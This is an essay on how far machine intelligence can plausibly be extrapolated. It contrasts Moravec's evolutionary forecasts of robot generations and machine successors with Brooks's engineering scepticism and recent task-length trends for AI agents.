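# How far can machine intelligence be extrapolated? Evolutionary analogies and the limits of plausible forecasting

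## What is being extrapolated, and what "plausible" means

Extrapolation means continuing a trend or pattern beyond its observed range. Since the 1970s, a small group of roboticists and futurists, of whom Hans Moravec is the best known, has used it to forecast machine intelligence. They extend two records, the growth of computing power and the history of life on Earth. Nervous systems took hundreds of millions of years to grow from a few cells to the human brain, and computing power has grown far faster. They conclude that machines will match human intelligence, surpass it and carry evolution on without people.

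Some of what these writers forecast now exists, and some is about as remote as it was fifty years ago. Much of the disagreement about the rest comes from imprecise terms.

### Possible, plausible and probable

Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, observed that practitioners of futures studies, the field that builds and compares scenarios of the future, often use these three words interchangeably. Voros (2017), in *The Futures Cone, use and history*, distinguishes them by the knowledge that each kind of future requires. A possible future might happen, even if it requires knowledge that nobody has yet (his example is warp drive). A plausible future could happen given our current understanding of how the world works. A probable future is likely to happen, usually because current trends lead to it. Probable futures are therefore a subset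 of plausible ones, which are a subset of possible ones.

Machines that settle other star systems without human help are possible, in that they would break no known law of physics, but nobody knows how to build one. A household robot that cooks, cleans and mends as well as a person is plausible, because engineers already have cameras, motors and learning methods that do parts of the job. It is probable that next year's AI models will finish longer programming tasks than this year's, because task lengths have been rising steadily.

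Voros treats these labels as judgements people make at a given moment. The Apollo 11 Moon landing passed through most of them, starting with "preposterous", before it became history. This gives bold forecasters some encouragement, but not much, because many ideas judged preposterous never become more plausible.

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann offers a finer scale. A thing is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if it also breaks no law of nature, which rules out perpetual motion. It is technically possible if people could also build it under Earth's conditions. It is feasible if it also fits the infrastructure, money, time, law and public acceptance of a particular world. It is plausible if people can also imagine it easily enough that its arrival would not greatly surprise them. Horse-drawn buses are feasible, since cities once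 ran them, but they are not a plausible form of public transport today. It makes sense to discuss how probable something is only once it is plausible.

So a forecast that physics allows must still pass three more tests before it is plausible. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accuses the philosopher Nick Bostrom of skipping them. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI, meaning a system that matches or exceeds people in virtually all cognitive tasks, makes a big assumption that could well turn out false. Nordmann replied that failing to prove a thing impossible is no reason to take it seriously. That seems right as a general rule, but his criticism of Bostrom has held up poorly, because forecasts of human-level AI well before 2050 are now common.

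Nordmann has another worry that is more relevant to machine intelligence. The statement "once machines think as well as people, they will plausibly build their own successors" contains two judgements, one about whether machines will ever think that well and one about what would happen if they did. Nordmann calls this plausibility squared, and holds that no foresight method can settle such a claim until someone restates it as a claim about present trends. Most of the more ambitious forecasts about machines have this form.

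*Negotiating Plausibility* (Selin, 2014) describes one attempt to check plausibility in practice, a project at Arizona State University on imagined products of nanotechnology, including a brain chip that feeds information to its user during rest. Scientists met in workshops to look for technical reasons why each product could not work. Colleagues at Georgia Tech then searched 4,700 publications for research already under way. Finally, the scientists worked backwards from the product to the present, listing the research it needed, the obstacles and rough dates. Selin claims only that the checks support one another, not that they are proof. Still, the backwards road map is a demanding test, and forecasts of machine intelligence seldom include one.

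Recent papers on AI don't agree on what "plausible" means either. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, base plausibility on the quality and direction of the evidence. Good evidence for a risk makes it "highly plausible", poor evidence makes it "weakly plausible", and very poor evidence leaves it "speculative" whichever way it points. They state that these ratings are not probabilities. The scoring guide in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) defines plausibility as likelihood by a given date. On its five-point scale, a harm with a weak mechanism scores 2, a coherent story that needs several optimistic assumptions scores 3, and one that fits observed trends scores 4. A forecast could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

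*Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013) comes closer to a usable standard, which is whether a scenario has enough evidence to count as "occurrable". Applied to machine intelligence, that standard makes a forecast plausible when someone can name a route from present machines to the outcome and give evidence for each stage, even if the outcome is still unlikely.

### Five claims that travel together

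Forecasts in Moravec's tradition usually contain five claims:

1. Computers will go on getting faster and cheaper.
2. Engineers will build human-level AI.
3. Robots will acquire human physical skill.
4. Machines will build and improve their successors unaided.
5. A machine civilisation will spread into space.

Each claim seems to follow from the one before, but each needs its own evidence. Sales records and speed tests can show that computers are getting faster, but not that anyone knows what program to run. Even Moravec's readers have trouble keeping these two claims separate. Yudkowsky (2021) says in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that Moravec predicted true machine intelligence for about 2010. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the essay that Moravec's sentence gave a date only for when a $10 million computer would be fast enough for it.

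Human-level AI would not by itself provide physical skill. A program can prove theorems without being able to fold a shirt, because folding a shirt takes hands, touch sensors and practice with cloth. An intelligent machine with good hands would still be unable to reproduce unaided, because building its successors without people requires mines, chip factories and power stations that also run without people. Designing a better program requires much less, and AI already helps with that. Expansion into space would require all of this to work far from repair facilities, and the machines, or whoever directs them, would have to choose to go.

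Survey forecasts depend heavily on the claim being forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Within a year, these dates had moved earlier by 13 and 48 years respectively, so neither deserves much trust. The 69-year gap between them is more informative than either date. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and they treat capability, deployment and social change as separate stages with separate timelines.

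In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky pointed out that different claims about a coming leap in intelligence support one another in their mild forms but contradict one another in their strong forms. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Extending it to 2099, past the arrival of machines cleverer than people, assumes that those machines will not speed up progress. Anyone who expects machines to improve their successors rapidly should therefore not expect the trend to hold once machines are cleverer than people.

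### Three kinds of inference

The simplest way to forecast future machines from present ones is to continue a trend. This works best when there are many measurements, when the cause of the trend is known and likely to persist, and when the trend measures the same thing the conclusion is about. Nordmann's *If and Then* gives an example of extrapolating without these conditions. Devices that let paralysed patients spell words on a screen by concentrating transmitted 2 bits a minute in 2002 and 40 four years later. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at a similar rate of progress, patients might reach the speed of natural speech by 2020.

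Two measurements are too few to support that extrapolation. A straight line through them gives about 173 bits a minute in 2020, while multiplying by twenty every four years gives about 1.4 million. Nordmann also objects that controlling a device by concentrating is different from communicating a thought, so a trend in device control does not lead to the communication of thoughts.

The case for extrapolating computing power is far stronger, because the record is long and, as Sarma and colleagues note, hardware economics drives the trend. Nordmann adds that Moore's Law came true partly because the computer industry used it as a road map. That gives a reason to rely on it within the industry, but not to extend it to technology in general.

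Even a good trend becomes less informative the further it is extrapolated. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the doubling time for the length of task that AI can reliably perform at five to seven months. The fast and slow ends of that range differ by a factor of 1.6 after one year and about eleven after five years, even if the doubling never slows. The post also recounts how researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that the curve was about to flatten, and how OpenAI and Anthropic released models the same day that kept to the trend. The curve could still flatten later, because an S-shaped curve looks exponential until it bends.

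An existence proof shows that a thing is possible by pointing to a case of it. Birds showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, though people watched them for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane. Because one case is enough and no later failure can undo it, this is the most secure of the three kinds of inference, but it also establishes the least. The human brain is a physical object that thinks, so the laws of physics permit thinking objects. This does not settle whether engineers can make one, from what materials, at what price or by what year.

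The third kind is analogy between processes, such as the argument that engineering should produce intelligence because evolution did so by trial and selection, and engineers also try things and keep what works. The strength of such an analogy depends on whether the two processes share the features that produced the result, rather than just a description. Nordmann criticizes a weak one from the bioethicist Arthur Caplan, who argued that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature, so technology for enhancing human minds and bodies would merely continue an old habit. Both plumbing and enhancement can be described as technology that improves life, but plumbing made the world more manageable without changing people's own limits. Sarma and colleagues are wary of historical analogies for AI on the more general ground that nothing like it has happened before.

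Moravec's kind of forecast uses all three. It treats the brain as the existence proof, takes its dates from the trend in computing, and bases most of what it predicts afterwards on the analogy with evolution.

### Natural selection and cultural evolution

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring inherit some of that variation, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of their differences. When all three conditions hold, the variants that reproduce more become more common, whether or not anyone intends it.

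A small reproductive advantage is enough for a variant to spread. Suppose one bacterium in a thousand carries a variant that gives it 1% more descendants per generation. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and carriers make up half the population after about 700 generations, unless chance wipes them out while they are still rare. This process, repeated over billions of years as new variants kept arising, produced eyes, wings and brains.

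Natural selection has no foresight, so it cannot favour a half-finished organ that lowers fitness now, even if the finished organ would be useful. An engineer can keep a failed prototype for ten years, borrow a part from an unrelated machine, or scrap a design and start again. But natural selection has involved far more trials than any laboratory has run, all of them in the real world.

Cultural evolution is change in the skills, ideas and tools that individuals pass to one another by learning instead of by genes. It can be much faster than genetic evolution because a child inherits genes only once, from two parents, but can learn from hundreds of people and improve what it has learned before teaching it to someone else. Moravec regards intelligent machines as the heirs of cultural evolution. The analogy with cultural evolution is more promising than the one with genetic evolution, since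 machines already come out of human culture and learn from its products.

### Machines in late 2026, and three positions

The strongest AI models now work as agents, programs that plan and carry out long tasks, alone or in teams. According to Sarma and colleagues, the testing organisation METR estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A year later, the best models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved famous open problems in mathematics and write most of the code at the leading AI companies, though no system yet builds its own successors without human help. Robots are less advanced. Driverless taxis carry passengers through city streets and humanoids do narrow factory jobs in trials, but no robot has the all-round physical skill of a person.

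People who accept all of that still draw very different conclusions. Moravec, and later the inventor Ray Kurzweil, believe the forces behind past growth will keep operating through human-level AI and beyond. They therefore consider the long record of life and computing a better guide than the failings of current machines.

Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts as evidence only what a robot does in an ordinary room without human help. In his view, a forecast is poorly supported once it assumes abilities that no machine has shown.

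Yudkowsky and Brooks are both scathing about Moravec's dates, but Yudkowsky expects machines far cleverer than people and regards the prospect as dangerous. He denies that anyone can use the computing power of a brain, or the amount of computation evolution took to produce one, to work out when such machines will arrive.

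## The case for extrapolating far

Writers began comparing machines with living lineages soon after Darwin published his theory. In 1863 the English author Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, sent a letter headed "Darwin among the Machines" to a Christchurch newspaper. He proposed a mechanical kingdom alongside those of plants and animals, and wished that someone would sort machines into genera and species. He argued that people were raising their own successors by improving machines every year, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler proposed destroying every machine at once, though he can't have been entirely serious.

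The Polish writer Stanisław Lem made the comparison with more care in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). He observed that new forms in both biology and technology tend to start as copies of old ones, as the first cars looked like carriages without horses. But he set out the differences too, above all that technology has designers with goals. He asked what a civilisation could do without contradicting known science, and largely left open whether or when any would do it. In Voros's terms, Lem wrote about possible futures, while Moravec tried to show that one of them was probable and gave dates.

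### Minds, aeroplanes and brute force

Moravec began *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978) by arguing that evolution had produced intelligence more than once. Octopuses and squid evolved their large brains and eyes separately from vertebrates, and birds do some of their learning with brain regions that mammals lack. He described a filmed octopus trying to get at a lobster in a corked fishbowl. It probed the bowl, retreated to its lair, then returned and eventually wrapped three arms around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. If several lineages had independently evolved such behaviour, intelligence was probably easier to construct than people assumed.

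Moravec also tried to explain how a blind search could find anything so complicated. The effort of trying every arrangement of a set of parts grows exponentially with the number of parts. With twelve parts and ten options for each, there are a trillion arrangements. Perfecting three sub-assemblies of four parts each takes only about 30,000 trials, plus perhaps a thousand more to plan how they fit together. This produces a design, though a clumsier one than the best possible. Moravec held that the same calculation applies to evolution and engineering, so anything that evolution had time to find can't be impossibly hard to design.

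The shortcut works only if the searcher can test each sub-assembly separately. An engineer can test a wing in a wind tunnel, but it is less obvious how to test part of a mind. Moravec's later work suggests that simpler animals are the tested stages.

He blamed the slow progress of AI on slow computers, which he estimated were about a million times less powerful than the human nervous system in tasks such as seeing. Early aviators had a similar problem with engines. He wrote that flight is heartbreakingly difficult without enough power for the weight, but that with enough, even a shingle will fly, and engineers can refine the aerodynamics afterwards. Fast computers would likewise let researchers try crude methods, compare them and improve them, and the improved programs would help with the next round.

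Moravec thought the hardware gap could close in ten years. If software kept pace, machines that think as well as people would begin to appear then, and fifteen years later they would cost about as much as a pocket calculator. This forecast put human-level AI in the late 1980s. He later moved the date by half a century.

Moravec's predictions about what would happen next changed much less. He expected intelligent machines to be cheaper to make and maintain than people, able to work in open space, and able to take jobs as the programmers and engineers who improve their own design. Societies compete, and those with more machines per person would grow faster, until the ratio of people to machines approached zero. This argument applies natural selection to societies, and it requires rival societies that are free to choose different mixtures of people and machines. Even without such rivals, Moravec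 thought holding back was suicidal, because a plague, an asteroid or less cautious aliens would eventually destroy a civilisation that had stayed weak.

### Beef Stroganoff in four generations

*The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) replaced the single leap with four generations of general-purpose robots. Each generation would take about a decade and match a cleverer kind of animal than the last. Moravec illustrated the first three with a robot making Beef Stroganoff in its owner's kitchen.

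The first generation, which Moravec expected between 2000 and 2010, would have wheels on telescoping legs, dexterous hands, cameras and a computer performing a billion operations per second. That would give it roughly the brainpower of a reptile and, in his phrase, "the personality of a washing machine". Its programs would be fixed sequences of steps. If the robot banged its elbow on a cabinet while chopping beef, it would do so again next time unless its owner found it another place to work or got the software company to fix the program.

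Second-generation robots (2010-2020) would learn roughly as a small mammal does. At each step, their programs would offer alternatives, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly the robot favours it. "Pain" programs would detect trouble such as collisions and lower the weights of whatever the robot had just done, while "pleasure" programs would raise them after a success. Suppose both hands start with a weight of 10, the robot chooses between them in proportion to their weights, and each bang of the right elbow lowers the right hand's weight by 1. After eight bangs, the robot would use its right hand only one time in six. An owner could also train the robot by saying "good" and "bad". Researchers now call this kind of learning reinforcement learning.

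Moravec had worked out a small example of this in his book *Mind Children* (1988). A robot sent to fetch a cup finds a door closed and knocks until somebody opens it, however long that takes. Some wasps get stuck in much the same way. If an experimenter keeps moving the caterpillar that a wasp has left beside her burrow, the wasp fetches it back and goes through the motions of opening the burrow each time, apparently without limit. For the robot, Moravec proposed a module that detects repetition and sends a weak pain signal, so that the robot gets bored and does something else. Readers' notes in biblio-excerptise's *Mind Children* object that a robot sent to wake a sleeper ought to go on knocking. This is a fair point, and it applies to the whole second generation of robots, because their behaviour can be only as sensible as someone's choice of what should cause them pain.

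The third generation (2020-2030) would think before acting, by first cooking the Stroganoff many times in a simulation of its surroundings. Whenever its simulated elbow hit a cabinet, the robot's weights would change as if the collision had been real, so the first actual meal would go smoothly. Afterwards the robot could replay what it did and try variations. The simulation would be hard to build because it must include things a camera can't see, such as what is probably in a cupboard, how much force turns a tap and which heights are dangerous. A robot with this kind of knowledge, which evolution took millions of years to build into animals, might be as clever as a monkey.

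In the fourth generation (2030-2040), engineers would join the simulator to a reasoning program. The reasoning programs of 1991 needed small amounts of clean information prepared by people, whereas camera data is large and noisy. A good simulator would already contain clean facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop. Moravec's Stroganoff example stops before this generation, but it is easy to extend. Told that a guest can't eat dairy, the robot could infer that it shouldn't use sour cream, search its model of the kitchen for a substitute and rehearse the new recipe. A robot with these faculties would have most human abilities and reason far better than people do.

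In *Rise of the Robots*, a magazine article published eight years later, Moravec kept the four generations and added computing speeds, scaled up from an estimate for the retina. A lizard-like robot would need 5,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second), a mouse-like one 100,000, a monkey-like one 5 million and a human-like one 100 million. He expected the lizard-like robot by 2010 and the human-like one by 2040, which meant a 20,000-fold increase in computing speed, or about fourteen doublings, in thirty years. Moravec reported that computing power for a given price had doubled every year in the 1990s, so he was allowing about twice as long for each doubling. This was a cautious forecast about hardware, but it rested on the bolder assumption that the software for each animal would be ready when the hardware was.

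He also described what would count against his view. If robots ever have enough computing power to match a whole brain but still lack some animal or human skill, then brains have an ability that computers don't, and science would have to find out what it is. He saw no sign of such an ability. The test is genuine but hard to apply, since robots may lack a skill only because nobody has written the right program.

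### Why robots would retrace animal evolution

The animal parallel came from disappointing results in robotics. In the early 1970s, researchers at Stanford and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology connected cameras and mechanical arms to computers whose reasoning programs performed about as well as college freshmen. The robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed. Moravec concluded in 1991 that AI had mechanised perhaps a millionth of the problem. Animals had been perfecting sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning was perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so machines still lacked most of what a brain does.

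He saw two ways to supply it. Researchers could copy nervous systems directly, but examining a working brain in detail is slow. Or they could build machines that must cope with the physical world, adding a few abilities at a time, as roboticists were already doing. He expected such a sequence of machines to resemble a sequence of animals with increasingly complex nervous systems. Roboticists could also look for hints in how animals had solved the same problems.

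*Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) presents this route as attractive because it requires no great theory of intelligence. Natural intelligence developed in small steps, each of which produced an animal that could survive. For robots, the equivalent of survival is finding buyers. According to Moravec, buyers rejected machines that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or ran over employees' feet, but would forgive a fault after six months. Sales of a robot that met this standard would fund the next one. Robot vacuum cleaners would lead to cleaners with arms, and those to machines that fetch, tidy and mow.

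Moravec wrote in *Robots That Rove* (1985) that the evolutionary pressures that shaped life were already "palpable" in robotics laboratories.

He backed the parallel with a line of actual robots:

- Around 1950 the psychologist William Grey Walter built "Tortoises", with a light sensor and two vacuum tubes each, that danced around a lighted hutch and went in to recharge when their batteries ran low. Moravec ranked them with bacteria.
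- The "Beast" of the early 1960s, at Johns Hopkins University, cruised white hallways by sonar and felt for wall sockets to plug itself into. It reached the level of *Paramecium*, a single-celled hunter of bacteria.
- Around 1970 the Stanford Cart and its neighbour Shakey chose their actions by putting television images through a large computer. Moravec compared this to the arrival of animals with nervous systems.
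- By 1980 the Cart could cross a 30-metre obstacle course in five hours, which he thought about right for a slug.
- Robots of the early 1990s mapped corridors as they drove, with the brainpower of a middling insect, and by 2000 his own laboratory had reached the guppy.

The list is suggestive, but Moravec chose both the robots and the animals, and nobody else scored the matches. The comparison also leaves out some of what the animals can do, such as a slug's ability to feed, mate and heal.

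He compared the largest nervous systems in the fossil record with the memory of common large computers. Worm-like animals with a few hundred neurons lived about 570 million years ago, and machines with a few hundred bits of storage appeared around 1940. Early fish reached perhaps 100,000 neurons some 470 million years ago, and computers had 100,000 bits by 1955. He expected 100 billion bits, one for each neuron in the human brain, to be standard by about 2005. Computer memory had grown roughly as much in a decade as nervous systems had in 100 million years, which is ten million times as fast.

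The match between bits and neurons is arbitrary, as Moravec said. He correctly added that shifting it leaves the growth rates unchanged, but if the match can be shifted, the comparison can't show when a computer equals an animal. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory holds 128 billion bits, more than the number of neurons in a human brain, but that doesn't show what the laptop can do.

His explanation of why complexity rises at all is better. He thought that new designs, in evolution and industry alike, are as likely to be simpler than their predecessors as more complex, so his explanation doesn't require a preference for complexity. The simple end of the range is already crowded with competitors, while the space beyond the most complex design so far is empty. Occasionally a design slightly more complex than any before it succeeds, which raises the upper limit. Disasters lower it, but parts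 of what was lost often survive elsewhere, as classical learning survived in the Islamic world after the fall of Rome. This gives a reason to expect the limit to keep rising, though not at any particular speed.

### Children of the mind

In Moravec's 1991 timetable, the fourth generation and its successors could replace people in every essential task after 2050, including running companies and doing research. Industry would move into space and leave the Earth as a subsidised nature reserve. Moravec wrote that "meek humans would inherit the earth" while the machines expanded into the rest of the universe.

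Moravec called these machines our children because they would inherit our culture, which he regarded as a second form of heredity beside DNA. They would learn human skills, and human values would shape them. In *Mind Children*, he described the moment when machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves as a genetic takeover, after which culture would pass from machine to machine and human DNA would be "out of a job". In his review, *No Loyalty to DNA*, the poet and novelist Brad Leithauser read the book as a proposal to redraw the tree of life, with the deepest division between organic and inorganic life. Butler had asked for something similar, but he thought of the machines as a rival kingdom, while Moravec thought of them as family.

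The family metaphor supports two conclusions. The first, that the machines would descend from human culture, is plainly right. The second, that people should welcome them, depends on the machines keeping human goals as well as human skills. In 1991 Moravec took it for granted that they would. By 2000 he wrote that the robots could displace people from existence "rather quickly", and that a comfortable retirement for humanity would take planning. People might create "tame" superintelligences to look after them for a while, but he thought the future belonged to the "wild" ones. He was still not much alarmed, because he saw the machines as humanity in a more potent form.

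Individual people might be able to join the machines. Moravec describes a procedure in which a robot surgeon scans the top layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that behaves as that layer does. Once the patient is satisfied that the two match, the surgeon lets the program take over, removes the tissue and moves down to the next layer. Eventually the skull is empty, and the mind is running on a computer whose speed can be adjusted. Moravec assumes that the result is still the patient, so someone who thinks it is only a copy will not see this as a way to join the machines.

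### A universe filled with thought

The abstract of Moravec's *Robot* (1999) predicts human-level machines in 2040 and machines that surpass people in 2050. Moravec had already described a more distant future in the 1992 essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, in which organisations of robots spread through space and rebuild what they occupy. At first they gain most by claiming new territory, but the frontier becomes a shrinking fraction of the whole. In a sphere, the outermost light-year makes up 27% of the volume when the radius is ten light-years, and 0.3% when it is a thousand. Eventually a competitor does better by using its existing matter more cleverly. Computation gradually replaces physical work, until every bit of activity in the inhabited universe is part of a meaningful calculation.

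Faster thought would also make that universe feel larger. *Pigs in Cyberspace* points out that signals would still take the same physical time to travel, so a faster mind would experience a longer wait for an answer. Light takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, which would seem like more than twenty minutes to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. In a passage reproduced by Elon University, Moravec predicted that a mature cyberspace, meaning this world of computation, would in effect be much bigger than the present physical universe, because hardly any existing matter does interesting work. In *The Senses Have No Future*, he expected a faster wave of pure cyberspace to overtake the advancing front of robots.

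No law of physics clearly forbids any of this, but the evidence does not extend nearly that far. No trend line exists for converting matter into thought, and the argument rests entirely on the assumption that competition will keep rewarding efficiency. Moravec acknowledged in 2000 that extrapolation, analogy, abstraction and reason were the only tools for looking into the future of the wild intelligences, and he called them "totally inadequate".

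### Extrapolating before the evidence is complete

People who defend extrapolation today usually mean something more modest. Shortly after ChatGPT launched in 2022, the economist Samuel Hammond compared it to the sea drawing back from the shore before a tsunami, while most people on the beach carried on as before. By 2026 few of them still doubted that a wave was coming, but many were ignoring the forecasts of its size. In FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators*, Hammond attributes this to "exponential blindness", the habit of repeatedly underestimating how fast AI improves.

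His argument has force because something that doubles quickly can grow a lot while people wait for firmer evidence. If the length of task that AI can do doubles every six months, it quadruples in a year. Sceptics also have a poor record of predicting when a trend will stop. The blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recounts how *World Energy Outlook* repeatedly forecast that new solar installations would level off, even as installations kept growing. Every exponential trend flattens eventually, but that does not mean it will flatten this year.

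In February 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks 14.5 hours long, about three times its estimate for Opus 4.5. *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a newsletter issue from that month, warns against taking the exact number seriously, since METR's own staff called the measurement noisy, and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored only 6.5 hours. The newsletter also passes on an explanation for such jumps. A model that fails at 1% of steps completes a hundred-step task 37% of the time. Halving the failure rate raises that to 61%, so a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the length of task a model can finish. (The newsletter says a thousand steps, but its percentages fit a hundred.)

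This kind of extrapolation makes fewer assumptions than Moravec's. He had to match computing speeds to animals and then assume that programs with similar abilities would follow. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* draws a similar contrast with more recent forecasts based on the computing power of brains, whose dates moved by decades depending on which biological process the forecaster chose. METR's trend measures what models actually do, and even a short continuation would matter. A working month is about 167 hours, or three and a half doublings from 14.5 hours. That would take under a year at one doubling every three months, and about two years at one every seven. But these are software tasks, and a model could keep to the trend without becoming able to do physical tasks such as chopping beef.

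## The case for staying close to working machines

Brooks starts from the machines that already do a job. In 2017 he read a news story predicting that robots would take half of all jobs in 10 to 20 years. The story seemed to predict that the number of grounds and maintenance workers in the US would fall from a million to 50,000. He asked how many robots were doing that work and how many realistic demonstrations there had been of robots doing it, and the answer to both questions was zero.

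Brooks is cautious for engineering reasons. Other sceptics argue that societies take up new tools slowly, or doubt that a computer could ever understand anything. These arguments limit different forecasts, and accepting one is no reason to accept the others.

### What Brooks thinks forecasters get wrong

The story about the groundskeepers comes from Brooks's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, in MIT Technology Review. One of the common mistakes it describes is to see a machine do something and assume it can do everything else that a person who did the same thing could do. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether it is edible. The image-labelling programs of 2017 could only produce the caption. Words like "learning" encourage this mistake because they cover such different things as getting used to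 chopsticks and finding one's way around a city.

The Frisbee example is dated, since today's language models answer such questions easily, but its warning still holds. A model that can explain exactly how to lift a patient out of bed may be of no use for lifting one.

Another mistake is "exponentialism", the assumption that exponential trends will continue. When Brooks ran a large laboratory at MIT, he used to show sponsors how much storage an iPod costing $400 or less had. The figure rose from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. Continuing that trend to 2017 gives 160,000 gigabytes, but the top iPhone that year had 256. Growth slowed because there was little reason to pay for more storage once a device could hold anyone's music, photos and apps, not because of a physical limit.

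This argument is a good answer to people who extend a curve without asking what drives it. It is weaker against METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, because an employer who can hand over a week's work would presumably like to hand over a month's. If that trend stops soon, the cause is more likely to be cost or the limits of current methods.

In 2017 Brooks expected the methods to be the problem. He called the success of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, an isolated event thirty years in the making. That view was a poor guide to the next nine years. In his November 2026 essay *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does*, he credits neural networks and reinforcement learning with "tremendous success after success" and says that nobody knows how far they can go.

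He now compares them with steam power. Steam engines began pumping water out of coal mines in 1712. More than fifty years later a much more efficient design made them useful in factories, and by about 1838 they could carry cargo across an ocean at a profit. Steam turbines have generated electricity since 1884. But around 1900 steam stopped being the answer to new problems. It lost the competition to power cars and was unsuitable for aeroplanes.

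Steam is an awkward example for a sceptic, though. Anyone who said in 1800 that steam power was near its limits would have been wrong for a century, and when it did reach them, people used other engines to fly. The comparison is a reason to doubt that present methods will lead all the way to human-level AI, but not to doubt that some method will.

Brooks also objects to how people imagine machines that don't exist yet. If someone showed Isaac Newton an iPhone, he could not guess that it needs recharging and might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks many people imagine artificial general intelligence in the same way. Nobody knows how to build it, so nobody knows its limits, and no evidence can count against any claim about its power. The same objection applies to Moravec's universe of pure cyberspace.

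A related mistake is to imagine one new invention in a world that otherwise stays the same. In the film *Bicentennial Man*, a humanoid robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. Brooks concludes that superintelligent machines would not take people by surprise, because people would already have lived with many lesser ones. That conclusion depends on how quickly one kind of machine follows another, and he gives little reason to expect this to happen slowly.

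### From idea to economy

Brooks does not deny that AI will matter enormously. He endorses Amara's Law, which holds that people overestimate what a technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do in the long run. His quarrel is mainly with dates. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separates four processes that forecasters often run together:

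- A research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. Brooks counts sixty years of research behind today's language models, whose artificial neurons took roughly their present form in 1960.
- Hype has no fixed length, but it can build up within a year. In mid-2025 no buses in San Francisco carried advertisements for AI agents. By August 2026 it was hard to find an AI advertisement on a bus that was about anything else.
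- Going from a well-engineered product to mass use takes twenty years or more for software, and longer for hardware. Bell Labs began developing the operating system Unix in 1969, and Microsoft adopted its free successor Linux only in 2012. In 1987 Brooks sat through a talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway near Munich. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator of driverless taxis, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny share of the city's cars.
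- Reshaping the world's economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale. Brooks gives domestic electrification and container shipping as examples.

These lengths come from examples that Brooks picked, so they are rules of thumb at best. The order of the stages is more useful because it lets a forecaster rule out some predictions. For example, if nobody can yet show a robot reliably helping an old person out of bed, care homes will not be full of such robots in eighteen months.

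Brooks expects a demonstration to work repeatedly, and he takes into account any people helping behind the scenes. Waymo's remote staff can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, and gig workers go out to shut doors that passengers leave open. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A leading roboticist punctures the hype about self-driving cars* (2026), Brooks thinks promoters avoid keeping their promises by redefining them, since "self-driving" originally meant that nobody controlled the car, even from a distance. He has a stake in this comparison because his company sells warehouse robots that have no remote operators. But the distinction is real and matters for any forecast in which machines work without people.

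By these standards, Moravec's timetable was far too tight. He gave each generation of robots a decade, which is the least Brooks allows for getting a new idea to work in a laboratory. That leaves no time to build, sell and service the machines, and their sales were supposed to pay for the next generation. Poor dexterity alone could delay the schedule. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, Brooks expects robot dexterity to remain "pathetic" compared with that of people beyond 2036.

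### Why capable machines might change society slowly

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, but their argument would hold even if the technology improved very fast. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish among the invention of new methods, the development of products, and the spread of those products through society. They regard electricity as a normal technology too, so the term is not meant to belittle AI.

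Electricity is also their best example of delay. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from installing it until they redesigned their factories around production lines, which also meant organising, hiring and training workers differently.

Learning from experience can also be slow. The game-playing program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, and it could lose a million games without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving gets them onto more roads, where they collect data for the next improvement. That took more than two decades, because a car's mistakes can hurt people.

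Such experience is needed even when test results are good. The health software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It had relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for the sepsis.

The evidence on how fast AI spreads is mixed. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI. That makes Brooks's twenty years for software look slow. But they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, so it had changed much less than the 40% figure suggests. Both numbers are now over two years old.

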